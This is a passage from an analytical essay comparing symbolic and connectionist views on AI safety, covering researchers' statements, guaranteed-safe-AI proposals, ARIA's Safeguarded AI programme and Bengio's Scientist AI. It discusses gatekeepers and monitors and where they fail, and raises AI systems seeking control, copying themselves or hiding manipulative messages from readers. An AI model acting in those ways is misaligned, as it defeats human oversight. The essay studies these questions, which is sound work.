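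All this suggests that Yudkowsky was committed to understanding a mind before building it. In a December 2008 essay, he wrote that people commonly make the mistake of trying to create intelligence without knowing what it is. When MinibearRex later posted a summary of that essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces programs that work without anyone knowing how. The objection has held up very well as a point about capability. But Yudkowsky had already accepted much of it in his 2006 draft, where he wrote that researchers need less understanding as computers become more powerful, and that evolution had produced human intelligence with none. He feared that faster computers would make it easier to build AI without making it any easier to build safe AI.

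Some evidence points the other way. In the same 1998 message, Yudkowsky insisted that people would have to program thought by hand, with a lot of hard work. This is close to the working method of symbolic AI, even though he rejected its theory of the mind. A standard of understanding that only hand-built designs can easily meet will always favour them. He also mocked enthusiasm for neural networks, remarking in 2008 that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years.

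The commitment to understanding had exceptions too. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that one route to safe AI might begin with emulating the brains of people with known motivations. An emulated brain would be an enormous network, and Muehlhauser noted that if anyone could build one today, it would be mostly a black box. The proposal makes sense only if a long record of good behaviour can sometimes substitute for knowing how a mind works. They did not trust artificial networks in the same way, perhaps because people have far more experience of human minds.

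Yudkowsky's low expectations of neural networks probably influenced what MIRI studied more than how dangerous it considered AI to be. A researcher who expects neural networks to achieve little has little reason to spend years learning how to study their internal workings. MIRI did not publish a research agenda specifically about advanced machine learning until 2016, four years after AlexNet.

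## Published statements about language models: do positions follow the two traditions?

Of five prominent researchers who have spoken about large language models, only Gary Marcus clearly holds the view on safety that his tradition would predict. If tradition determined these views, researchers with a background in symbolic AI would be pessimistic about making neural networks safe, and connectionists would be optimistic. Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy belong to neither tradition. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are connectionists, yet both doubt that today's methods are enough. Tradition is easier to see in what these researchers would build instead.

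### What the five researchers say

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the closest of the five to symbolic AI. His early experiments suggested that seven-month-old babies can learn an abstract pattern from syllables such as "ga ti ga" and notice when new syllables break it. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020), he cited this work as a reason to build symbols into AI. He wanted to combine them with deep learning because hand-written knowledge usually covers too little.

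In December 2025, Marcus said of language models that "you can't really align them" (that is, make them do what people want), according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Developers can tell a model not to make things up or harm people, but it may do so anyway. Marcus blames the lack of a world model, a description of how the world responds to actions. His examples show that instructions alone do not guarantee compliance, but not that training, filters and human checks could never make failures rare enough for a particular use. He is more hopeful about ordinary software, and people can check the code a model writes even if they cannot check the model. In his newsletter, he recommends his 2026 talk on why software verification is "more important than ever in the LLM era".

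Russell's background in probability and logic does not predict either attitude to neural networks. He complains that nobody understands them. In a written statement to the US Senate, he called trained deep-learning systems black boxes. In January 2026 he compared AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aircraft. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and the breeders say they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested that training a black box with 10 trillion parameters may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it does not support the guarantees people require.

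Russell suggested that an acceptable risk of human extinction might be one in 100 million per year. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly 300 million years of trouble-free operation, so the evidence would have to come from understanding the system or proving something about it. People do trust some animals whose brains they can't explain, such as guide dogs, on the basis of training and tests, but Russell wants much more safety than tests can establish.

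In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026) the same month, Russell said that developers should have to prove their systems safe, but admitted that "safe" is hard to define for a general-purpose AI, which can do harm in countless ways. For an aircraft, it means not touching the ground unless someone wants it to. He therefore proposed "behavioral red lines", things an AI must never do, such as copying itself without permission, impersonating a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These are narrower than "do no harm", though someone still has to define "advising" precisely enough to check it. He saw about a 25 percent chance that the breakthroughs needed for human-level AI would arrive before the investment bubble bursts. He thought this would in some ways be worse than a burst, because nobody would know how to control the resulting AI.

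LeCun has criticised language models, even though he pioneered the type of network behind AlexNet. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers use to improve a model's behaviour. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he gave as a reason that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but there are always many rarer ones, and the model produces nonsense on some of them. Stellar Moments reports that in another talk he argued that nobody can ever guarantee a language model's behaviour, because its training covers only a tiny subset of the possible prompts.

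Marcus had made almost the same argument in the 2020 debate, saying that a purely data-driven system would stay vulnerable because there would always be cases nobody had thought of. His opponent, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, replied that the image classifiers people had fooled had learned from only 10 or 20 million images and needed far more. Lange's reply fits the simple prediction for a connectionist, but LeCun, a far more prominent connectionist, now agrees with Marcus. Marcus and LeCun's argument is sound with regard to guarantees. But networks can handle cases outside their training data, as Hinton's family-tree network did, so the small share of prompts covered doesn't show how often a model will fail.

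Hinton has put more trust in tests than in explanations. In a 2018 interview with Wired, he said it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on knowing how an AI system works, and that they should judge systems by their performance. But tests of present systems can't settle his main worry, which is about future ones. He has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and he expects systems more intelligent than people to seek more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that his proposed remedy is to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people. Hinton told CNN that he did not know how to do this technically.

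Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began in security research, working on recognising people by their behaviour, such as how they play poker. He believes that controlling superhuman AI is impossible. In a 2017 paper on what he calls verifier theory, he pointed out that any person or program that checks a proof can make mistakes, so each checker needs another to check it. More checking therefore increases confidence in the proof without ever making it complete.

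This is true of proofs about rules as well as networks, but using several independent checkers can make missed faults rare. If three checkers each miss one fault in a hundred, all three will miss only one in a million. Yampolskiy answered, in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that small error rates add up. A system that makes a billion decisions a second will make about 3 × 10^18 in a century, so even one error per trillion decisions would mean about three million errors. Whether this leads to disaster depends on how many of the errors are catastrophic and whether people can correct them in time, and his argument about verifiers doesn't establish either.

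### How many fit the prediction

| Researcher | Background | What can be verified | Can language models be made safe? | Main reason | Simple prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science, with symbols as an essential part of thought | Ordinary software, including code that models write | No | They lack world models and may ignore instructions | Fits |
| Stuart Russell | Probability combined with logic | Red lines, if people understand the system | Probably not with current methods | Nobody knows how they work | Does not apply |
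| Yann LeCun | Connectionist | That a planning system keeps to its guardrails | Not with any guarantee | Training covers too few prompts | Exception |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Connectionist | Performance in tests | Uncertain, with no known method for very intelligent systems | More intelligent systems will seek control | Exception |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer security | Limited systems, with high but never complete confidence | No, and nor can any superhuman AI | Every verifier needs verifying | Does not apply |

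One of the five fits the prediction, two are exceptions, and the prediction does not apply to the other two. LeCun is an exception because he is committed to learning with neural networks in general, not to language models, which he sees as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). The systems he wants to build instead would also be neural networks. Hinton is an exception because he is so confident in neural networks that he expects them to become more intelligent than people, which he fears.

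The count depends heavily on how one classifies people. Russell has proposed combining probability with first-order logic, so a reader could call him partly symbolic and count him as a fit. LeCun also fits if the question is whether any neural-network AI can be safe, since he thinks his own designs can be. Hinton's estimate implies an 80 to 90 percent chance that humanity survives, which some would call optimistic. The total could therefore be anything from one to four. Even if everyone fit, it would prove little with so few people. If each person's attitude were decided by a coin toss, all three people to whom the prediction clearly applies would fit it one time in eight.

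Marcus, Russell and LeCun come from different backgrounds but agree that nobody can guarantee how a language model will behave. This suggests that technical facts account for much of their diagnosis. But each recommends a remedy he has long worked on. Marcus wants hybrids of networks and symbols, Russell wants machines that are explicitly uncertain about what people want, and LeCun wants learned world models. Allegiance may therefore influence the choice of remedy more than the diagnosis.

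### Limits of the sample

All five are famous partly because they have strong opinions. Journalists have less reason to interview a connectionist who finds language models flawed but manageable. The table also leaves out people such as Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who study trained networks hoping to make them safe.

Public statements also serve the speaker's purposes. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Brown University says has raised over $1 billion, so he has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to the CEOs of AI companies because they have a "vested interest" in their products, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also called people who would block language models as dangerous "medieval" obscurantists that year. He was arguing against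 restrictions on open models, a separate question from whether anyone can verify them.

Russell leads an association that campaigns for red lines, and Marcus and Yampolskiy have both written books warning about AI. The Decoder notes that Hinton left Google to speak more freely, so he has one less reason to hold back, though he could still be wrong. These interests mean that a short, quotable statement may be firmer than the speaker's considered view, though they do not show that anyone is insincere.

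### Where LeCun and Hinton disagree about control

In August 2025 LeCun described Hinton's maternal instincts as a simplified version of his own proposal, which he calls objective-driven AI. The two ideas differ more than that suggests. In LeCun's design, a world model M predicts what each action a will do to the current state of the world s:

predicted next state = M(s, a)

The system uses these predictions to search for a series of actions that achieves its objective without breaking any guardrail. The Decoder reports that one of LeCun's guardrails is not to swing an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot has to carry a knife to the sink and must keep it at least 50 centimetres from everyone. The world model predicts that the fastest route will pass 30 centimetres from a child and a slower one 70 centimetres away. The robot takes the slower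 route, because the program never carries out a plan that fails the check, however fast it is.

LeCun says that such a system must obey its guardrails "by construction", in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes at length. The post rejects Bengio's view that AI should not have goals. But the guardrails are guaranteed to hold only for the predicted distances. If the child steps 30 centimetres closer than predicted, the knife passes within 40 centimetres. Searching through many plans makes this problem worse, because the fastest plan that passes the check may well be one where the model has overestimated the distance.

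LeCun's world model would learn from data, so its training, like a language model's, would cover only a tiny share of the situations it could meet. He treats this as decisive against language models but not against his own design. That looks like a double standard and is some evidence of allegiance. But his design includes a separate check on every plan, which adds protection that a language model lacks on its own. How much protection it adds depends on how accurate the predictions are, and some of his guardrails, such as empathy, are much harder to define than a distance.

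Hinton doubts that any such constraint would hold against a much more intelligent system. According to illuminem, he told CNN that forcing AI to "submit" is misguided, whereas submission to humans is one of LeCun's guardrails. Hinton thinks a capable system will find it useful to gain control whatever its goal is, so people should try to make it want to protect them. He cites mothers and babies as the only case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. The analogy doesn't explain how to make AI want to protect people, and human mothers sometimes harm their children.

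LeCun and Manyika discuss AI systems as research assistants that may solve individual problems better than scientists do. LeCun compares them to doctoral students and says that "we will still be their boss". He adds that students, unlike these assistants, are meant to become independent. He thinks designers can leave this independence out of AI systems, while Hinton thinks it will emerge from the pursuit of almost any goal. Their shared connectionist tradition cannot explain their disagreement about what very intelligent systems will do.

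### The neurosymbolic argument for reliability

Neurosymbolic AI combines learned networks with explicit symbols or rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call it the most promising route to trustworthy AI, and perhaps the only one. They argue in part that a neural network outputs probabilities, so it may eventually produce any forbidden output whose probability is above zero.

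Suppose a network recommends a daily dose of 5 milligrams with a probability of 0.6, 10 milligrams with a probability of 0.3, and 50 milligrams with a probability of 0.1. The permitted maximum is 20 milligrams. One neurosymbolic method adds a penalty during training:

penalty = −ln P

Here P is the total probability of the permitted doses. It starts at 0.9, which gives a penalty of about 0.105, and training pushes it towards 1. But if P reaches only 0.999, a million recommendations will still include about 1,000 forbidden doses.

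*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method, a shield layer, which sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero. Here it would remove the 50-milligram dose and divide the other probabilities by 0.9, leaving 0.67 for 5 milligrams and 0.33 for 10. The system could then never recommend more than 20 milligrams, however badly the network had learned, but it could still recommend the wrong one of the permitted doses.

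One of their co-authors, Artur d'Avila Garcez, also wants to use symbols to check what a network has learned. *AI beyond ChatGPT* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes a cycle in which engineers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason about it formally, and build the resulting knowledge back into the network before training it further. An earlier project extracted such knowledge from a network that predicts problem gambling and used it to look for indirect gender bias. But extracted rules can fail to match the network's behaviour or be too long to read, as Andrews, Diederich and Tickle found in the 1990s. D'Avila Garcez acknowledges that extracting useful descriptions from very large networks is still a core challenge.

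Some of the best examples of this approach come from mathematics. Belle and Marcus cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests steps and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Lean rejects an invalid step no matter how the model came up with it. This works well because a theorem's formal statement specifies everything the proof has to establish.

Outside mathematics, explicit symbols help only if they capture what matters. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if two situations have the same symbolic description, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart. A traffic light reduces a junction to red, yellow or green. If the light is green at two junctions but a child has run into the road at one of them, a rule that depends only on the colour must give the same answer at both. It will either send the car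 towards the child or stop it at the empty crossing, and proving that the car obeys the rule would not prevent the mistake.

Even if a system has a symbol for pedestrians, a network must still recognise them. Marconato and colleagues, whose 2023 research Belle and Marcus cite, studied how this can go wrong. Suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop at the right times, so neither the rule nor the training data will reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights.

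Belle and Marcus concede much of this objection. They say that a network may not obey the rules used in its training, that formal methods may miss harms nobody can quantify, and that their approach is not "a magic solution for trustworthiness". These concessions make it hard to accuse them of a double standard. The evidence they cite that language models struggle with reasoning has dated quickly, but their point about guarantees would hold even if the models reasoned perfectly most of the time.

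### Symbols as an interface

In July 2026 Jun Sun, who works on formal methods at Singapore Management University, proposed that symbols belong mainly at the boundary between AI systems and people. In Sun's account, early computers had so little memory and data that programmers had to greatly simplify the world and use explicit reasoning to make up for the lost detail. Today's networks keep much more detail and need less of this reasoning. Human memory and attention have not grown in the same way, so people still need short, explicit descriptions. Self-driving cars might one day coordinate at a junction without traffic lights, but a pedestrian would still need a signal. Similarly, a regulator could hardly write a law about the numbers inside a neural network.

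Under this proposal, engineers state in symbols what a system must and must not do, then verify or monitor its behaviour without having to describe its internal workings. For example, a rule might forbid an AI agent that answers a company's email from sending customer records to an outside address without approval. A monitor can check each outgoing message and block any that breaks the rule. This method can be used with any network, and because the monitor can be a small conventional program, engineers may be able to prove that it is correct. But a monitor that checks only email will miss records that the agent puts in a shared folder outsiders can open.

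Sun's objection to symbolic reasoning also applies to symbolic monitors, because a specification leaves things out too. Sun further suggests that an explanation need not reproduce everything a network computes, as long as it helps people understand and predict what the system does. This standard is reasonable for everyday use but risky as evidence of safety. MYCIN's explanations showed the rules it was running, whereas a simplified account of a network could be convincing and still omit the step that makes the network dangerous.

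Sun presents no experiments, and specialists in formal methods would benefit if everyone needed more specifications. But the proposal concedes a good deal to connectionism. Newell and Simon thought that general intelligence requires a system of symbols. Sun accepts that networks may need little explicit symbolic reasoning, but still wants people to write down what the networks must do. A connectionist can accept this without giving up any connectionist beliefs. LeCun's guardrails are explicit limits of this kind, and he would place them around a system that learns almost everything else from data.

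## Research programmes built on explicit models and proof

The largest recent effort to make AI safe by proof cannot simply be classed as symbolic AI. Two well-known deep-learning researchers co-wrote its founding paper, and one of its sharpest critics builds tools for checking software. A UK government agency has backed a programme based on the same ideas with £59 million. As AI systems became good at finding proofs, the programme shifted from controlling physical systems to verifying software, where specifications are easier to write.

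How people spend their money and years of work is useful evidence of what they believe, because it requires more commitment than a remark to a journalist. The evidence is imperfect, since an agency spends public money and a company may only be betting that customers will pay.

### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

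The world model is the main difference between this approach and the neural network verification competition, where proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Whether an output will hurt someone depends on what happens afterwards, so a proof about harm must also describe those later events. The description could be an unreadable simulator learned from data, a set of causal models that human experts have checked line by line, or, most ambitiously, a model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues regard an unreadable simulator as too weak for a real guarantee.

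Certificates also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that a forbidden event never happens in the world model. A proof that the event's probability is below some number, such as one in a million, is weaker but often more realistic. An estimate that is certain to approach the right answer eventually, but after an unknown amount of computing time, is weaker still. A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people can rely on the proof without understanding it or the AI.

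The case for all this work rests on the limits of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge example is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins, inspections and tests.

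### An example with a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a town's water tank, and the water must never rise above 200 centimetres. Each minute the AI reads a float sensor and decides how much water to let in. An engineer writes this world model:

- In one minute the level h changes by u − d centimetres, where u is the water the AI lets in and d is the water the town uses, which is between 0 and 4.
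- The sensor reading m is never more than 2 centimetres away from h.
- Closing the valve makes u equal to 0.

The specification is that h never exceeds 200. A small program, often called a gatekeeper, sits between the AI and the valve. It approves a request for u only if m + 2 + u ≤ 200, and otherwise closes the valve.

The proof starts with a tank whose level is at most 200. If the gatekeeper approves the request, the next level is at most h + u, which is at most m + 2 + u because h is at most m + 2. The gatekeeper has already checked that m + 2 + u is no more than 200. If the gatekeeper closes the valve instead, the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still at most 200 a minute later, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

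The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses u. The AI could be a neural network with a trillion parameters that nobody understands, and the water would still stay below the limit. This is the great attraction of the approach and explains why someone who builds neural networks might support it.

The proof depends most on the assumption about the sensor. Suppose the float sticks at 150 when the water is at that level, the AI asks for 10 centimetres a minute, and the town is using no water. The gatekeeper approves every request, because 150 + 2 + 10 is only 162, and the water passes 200 in the sixth minute. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank with a working sensor, which this tank no longer has.

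Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 525,600 minutes, so if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59 percent chance of a year without an overflow. Getting to 99.95 percent requires an ε of about one in a billion, and testing alone would take some 5,700 years without a fault to establish that. An engineer would instead add a second sensor. If each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong in a given minute, and the faults are independent, both will be wrong only once in ten billion minutes. The guarantee then depends on the faults being independent, and they would not be if a hard frost froze both floats at once.

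### The 17 authors

Researchers from several fields wrote the paper. This table groups them by the work they were best known for before the paper was published, and a few could go in more than one row.

| Background | Authors |
|---|---|
| Formal methods and logic | Alessandro Abate, Clark Barrett, Joseph Halpern, Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing |
| Probabilistic models | Stuart Russell, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Joshua Tenenbaum |
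| Deep learning | Yoshua Bengio, Christian Szegedy |
| AI safety research and organisation | Nora Ammann, Ben Goldhaber, Joar Skalse |
| Other or mixed | David Dalrymple (software and mathematics), Steve Omohundro (physics and machine learning), Max Tegmark (physics), Ding Zhao (robotics) |

The largest group comes from logic and from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. Barrett, for example, co-created Reluplex. Most of these researchers had worked on proof for decades before they wrote about advanced AI, so their support fits the explanation that a person's view of proof comes first. None of the 17 is best known for building expert systems.

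Bengio and Szegedy fit neither that explanation nor the idea that connectionists dismiss proof. The paper credits both as core authors, while it lists four of the five researchers in the first row only as contributors. Szegedy was lead author of the 2013 paper that showed how tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it, and he later worked on training networks to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Someone who has seen networks fail at first hand may want stronger evidence than tests, whatever tradition they come from. Still, two people are a small sample, and neither Hinton nor LeCun signed.

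### Does the difficulty move into the world model?

Ammann replied to the plan's critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), and considered the most substantial critiques to be Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds does not oppose formal tools, and he maintained Hypothesis, a program that about a million developers use to test software by trying many random inputs against a stated property. He attended the workshop where the paper presenting the plan took shape, and was offered co-authorship.

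Hatfield-Dodds (2024) began his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, with neural networks, whose weights he called "completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools. Ammann largely agreed, but answered that the proofs would be about the world model and the AI's proposed actions, as in the tank example. A leading supporter and a leading critic therefore accept the same technical fact about networks but disagree about whether it matters.

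Their real disagreement is about the world model. Hatfield-Dodds said that anyone who proves an AI safe according to a world model has not solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". They still have to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson made a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

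Ammann replied that a model can be true without being exact. The tank's model predicts only that the town will use between 0 and 4 centimetres of water a minute. If the limits are wide enough to include whatever really happens, a proof that covers everything within them covers that too. Computer scientists call such a model a sound overapproximation. Ammann added that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can challenge them.

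This is a good answer when wide limits are still useful, as they are for the tank, but limits can also be so wide that the system is allowed to do almost nothing. Ammann's example concerns machines that make DNA. A checker could test whether any protein made from a virus's DNA might help the virus enter a human cell, and reject the DNA if so, without simulating a whole infection. This would block dangerous viruses that work this way, but Ammann concedes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible.

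Earlier, Hatfield-Dodds had criticised Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that DNA machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thought would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler. A board of experts would list permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. Engineers may well be able to build such a machine, but the board would have to make the hard biological judgement, and the proof would not show whether the board was right. Hatfield-Dodds's description of a difficulty that moves around is accurate here. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because a rogue AI that could persuade a busy laboratory technician could not persuade the machine to make a sequence that is not on the list.

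Ammann also recommended monitoring a system while it runs, to notice when reality departs from the model. If 10 centimetres of water enter the tank each minute and at most 4 leave, the sensor's reading should rise by at least 2 centimetres a minute, even if the sensor's error changes as much as the model allows. A reading stuck at 150 breaks this rule at once, and the monitor can close the valve. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but said that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful, though, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. A monitor will still miss some errors, such as a float that always reads 30 centimetres too low but moves up and down normally. Its readings will look fine until the tank overflows.

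Dickson doubted that any guarantee would last for more than a short time. Ammann responded by proposing to pair the clever controller with a simple backup, such as closing the valve. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over a couple of steps from now. This works less well for a system with no safe way to stop, such as a car in fast traffic, which needs a backup driver good enough to pull over.

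People are the hardest thing to model, and a highly capable AI might hide a message in its answer that manipulates the reader. Ammann proposed asking only questions with a single correct answer and requiring a proof that the answer given is the only correct one. The AI could then either give the answer or withhold it, which limits its influence to one bit of information per question. This restriction also excludes most of what people want from a language model, such as essays and advice, because these have many acceptable answers.

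Ammann wrote that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe. It is better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and critical software. Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that supporters talked about narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the plan could work, but about the dangers of general AI when asked why it mattered. He admitted that these were often different people. This seems the most damaging criticism, because chatbots and general-purpose agents are the systems that most people now use. Ammann replied that secure infrastructure would limit the harm any AI could do. That aim is sensible, but much more modest than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

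The participants did not see this as a dispute over symbolic versus connectionist AI. Omohundro compared the sceptics to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose 1979 paper against program proof had, in his opinion, set computer science back by decades. Hatfield-Dodds called the plan "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The best hope for a demonstration was Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund ambitious research. According to ARIA, Dalrymple designed and directed the programme, and Bengio became its scientific director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the total budget as £59 million.

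In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to build gatekeepers from the most advanced neural networks. One network would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid and specify what counts as safe. Another would search for proofs. A training process would then turn a powerful general model into a specialised controller that was easier to verify.

Dalrymple wrote that people could not create the language for describing the world by hand, as the founders of symbolic AI had hoped to, and quoted Sutton's "The bitter lesson" in support. Under the plan, people would supply only a general framework, much as mathematicians supply differential equations, and AI assistants would fill in the details under expert supervision. The finished model still had to be explicit and readable so that people could audit it. The programme thus combined a connectionist expectation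 about which methods would work with a standard of understanding that most symbolic researchers would share.

ARIA's theory grants went mainly to specialists in explicit mathematics. Its *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, six of which mention category theory (the study of how mathematical structures fit together) in their titles. Others concern probability, Petri nets and the verification of neural networks.

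Each part of the 2024 plan was meant to disprove something that sceptics believed:

| Part of the plan | Sceptical belief | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and tools for models and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded and renamed "tooling" |
| Machine learning, £18 million | A provably safe system could not compete economically | Cancelled in November 2025 |
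| Applications, such as power grids and clinical trials | Nobody would use such systems | Redirected to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple hoped that successful experiments in the programme would change what governments thought possible. In his simplified model, governments currently believe that AI with safety guarantees would take 30 years to develop and would deliver about 3 percent of the profit of unrestricted AI, so they have no reason to wait for it. If the programme could persuade them that it would take 13 years and deliver 6 percent, they might rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. These figures are illustrative guesses.

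In 2025 ARIA invited applications for the whole £18 million machine-learning budget as a single grant, with a deadline of 1 October. By late November it had stopped the selection. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the grant was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the reply was "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. (Dalrymple's own views on AI safety changed over the same period.)

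ARIA then changed the applications, dropping the planned second round of projects on physical systems but letting the first round run to completion. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA explained that AI was advancing faster than it had projected, and that the original plan had assumed that dangerous models might not become openly available. That assumption proved false. This matters to the design because a gatekeeper restrains only an AI that has to go through it. If anyone can download a powerful model and run it without a gatekeeper, protecting the systems it might attack becomes more urgent.

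Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), moves the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and describes international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely to come in time. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA has also announced £20 million for cybersecurity, enough for three to six teams with about £2.5 to £3.5 million each. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the teams will build important software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, working in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break into each component.

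Cancelling the £18 million machine-learning grant was a bet on neural networks, made because they were improving so fast. A director who favoured symbolic AI out of distrust for networks would hardly have made it. ARIA changed its methods when the evidence changed but kept its commitment to explicit models and proof. This is roughly what one would expect if the commitment is to a standard of evidence rather than to a tradition.

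The change also postponed the most informative test of the critics' main objection. A controller that ran part of a real power grid better than existing methods, with a proof of its safety, would have shown that a world model can be accurate enough to be useful. Software is the one area where Hatfield-Dodds already supported using proof. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI, not any failure to model the physical world, so the decision does not show that the critics were right. Ammann still intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

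### Scientist AI

In his own proposal, Bengio accepts that people will often be unable to write the world model themselves. He would train neural networks to write it and to track their own uncertainty. The system, which he later called Scientist AI, would have no goals in the world. It would propose theories that could explain the data, estimate how probable each theory is, and use all of them to answer questions, such as how likely a planned action is to cause harm. Scientist AI could therefore act as a gatekeeper for another AI.

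Averaging over the theories is not always cautious enough. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.028. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues suggested finding the theory with the largest product and acting as if it were true. Theory B has the largest product here, so the system would put the risk at 0.2 and probably block the action.

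This rule guarantees that the system's estimate of the risk is at least as high as the real risk, provided the true theory is at least as probable as the chosen one. Let p and q be the probabilities of the true theory and the chosen theory, and let s and t be the risks of harm that they imply. The chosen theory has the largest product of probability and risk, so qt ≥ ps. If p ≥ q, then t ≥ s. With enough data of the right kind, the true theory should eventually become the most probable. But if theory C is true and the system has not yet seen enough evidence for it, the real risk is 0.9 and the estimate of 0.2 is far too low.

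The true theory also has to be on the list from the start, and a neural network has to estimate the probabilities well, since computing them exactly is impossible for all but small problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many learned models are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Bengio's hope that more computation will steadily improve the estimates is a connectionist one. His certificate is therefore weaker than the tank's, because it guarantees the right answer only eventually, and people cannot always tell when they have reached it.

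In 2025 Bengio and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a research proposal that reported no working Scientist AI. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one. It had about $30 million from donors, a small sum by the standards of companies that train leading models. The plan's central claim, that a network can estimate such probabilities reliably at a useful scale, needs experimental support.

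### Software that comes with a proof

Progress has been much faster with software. People now often describe a program to a language model in ordinary words and use whatever it returns, which is known as "vibe coding". In "vericoding", they give the model a formal specification, and it must return a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker then verifies the proof.

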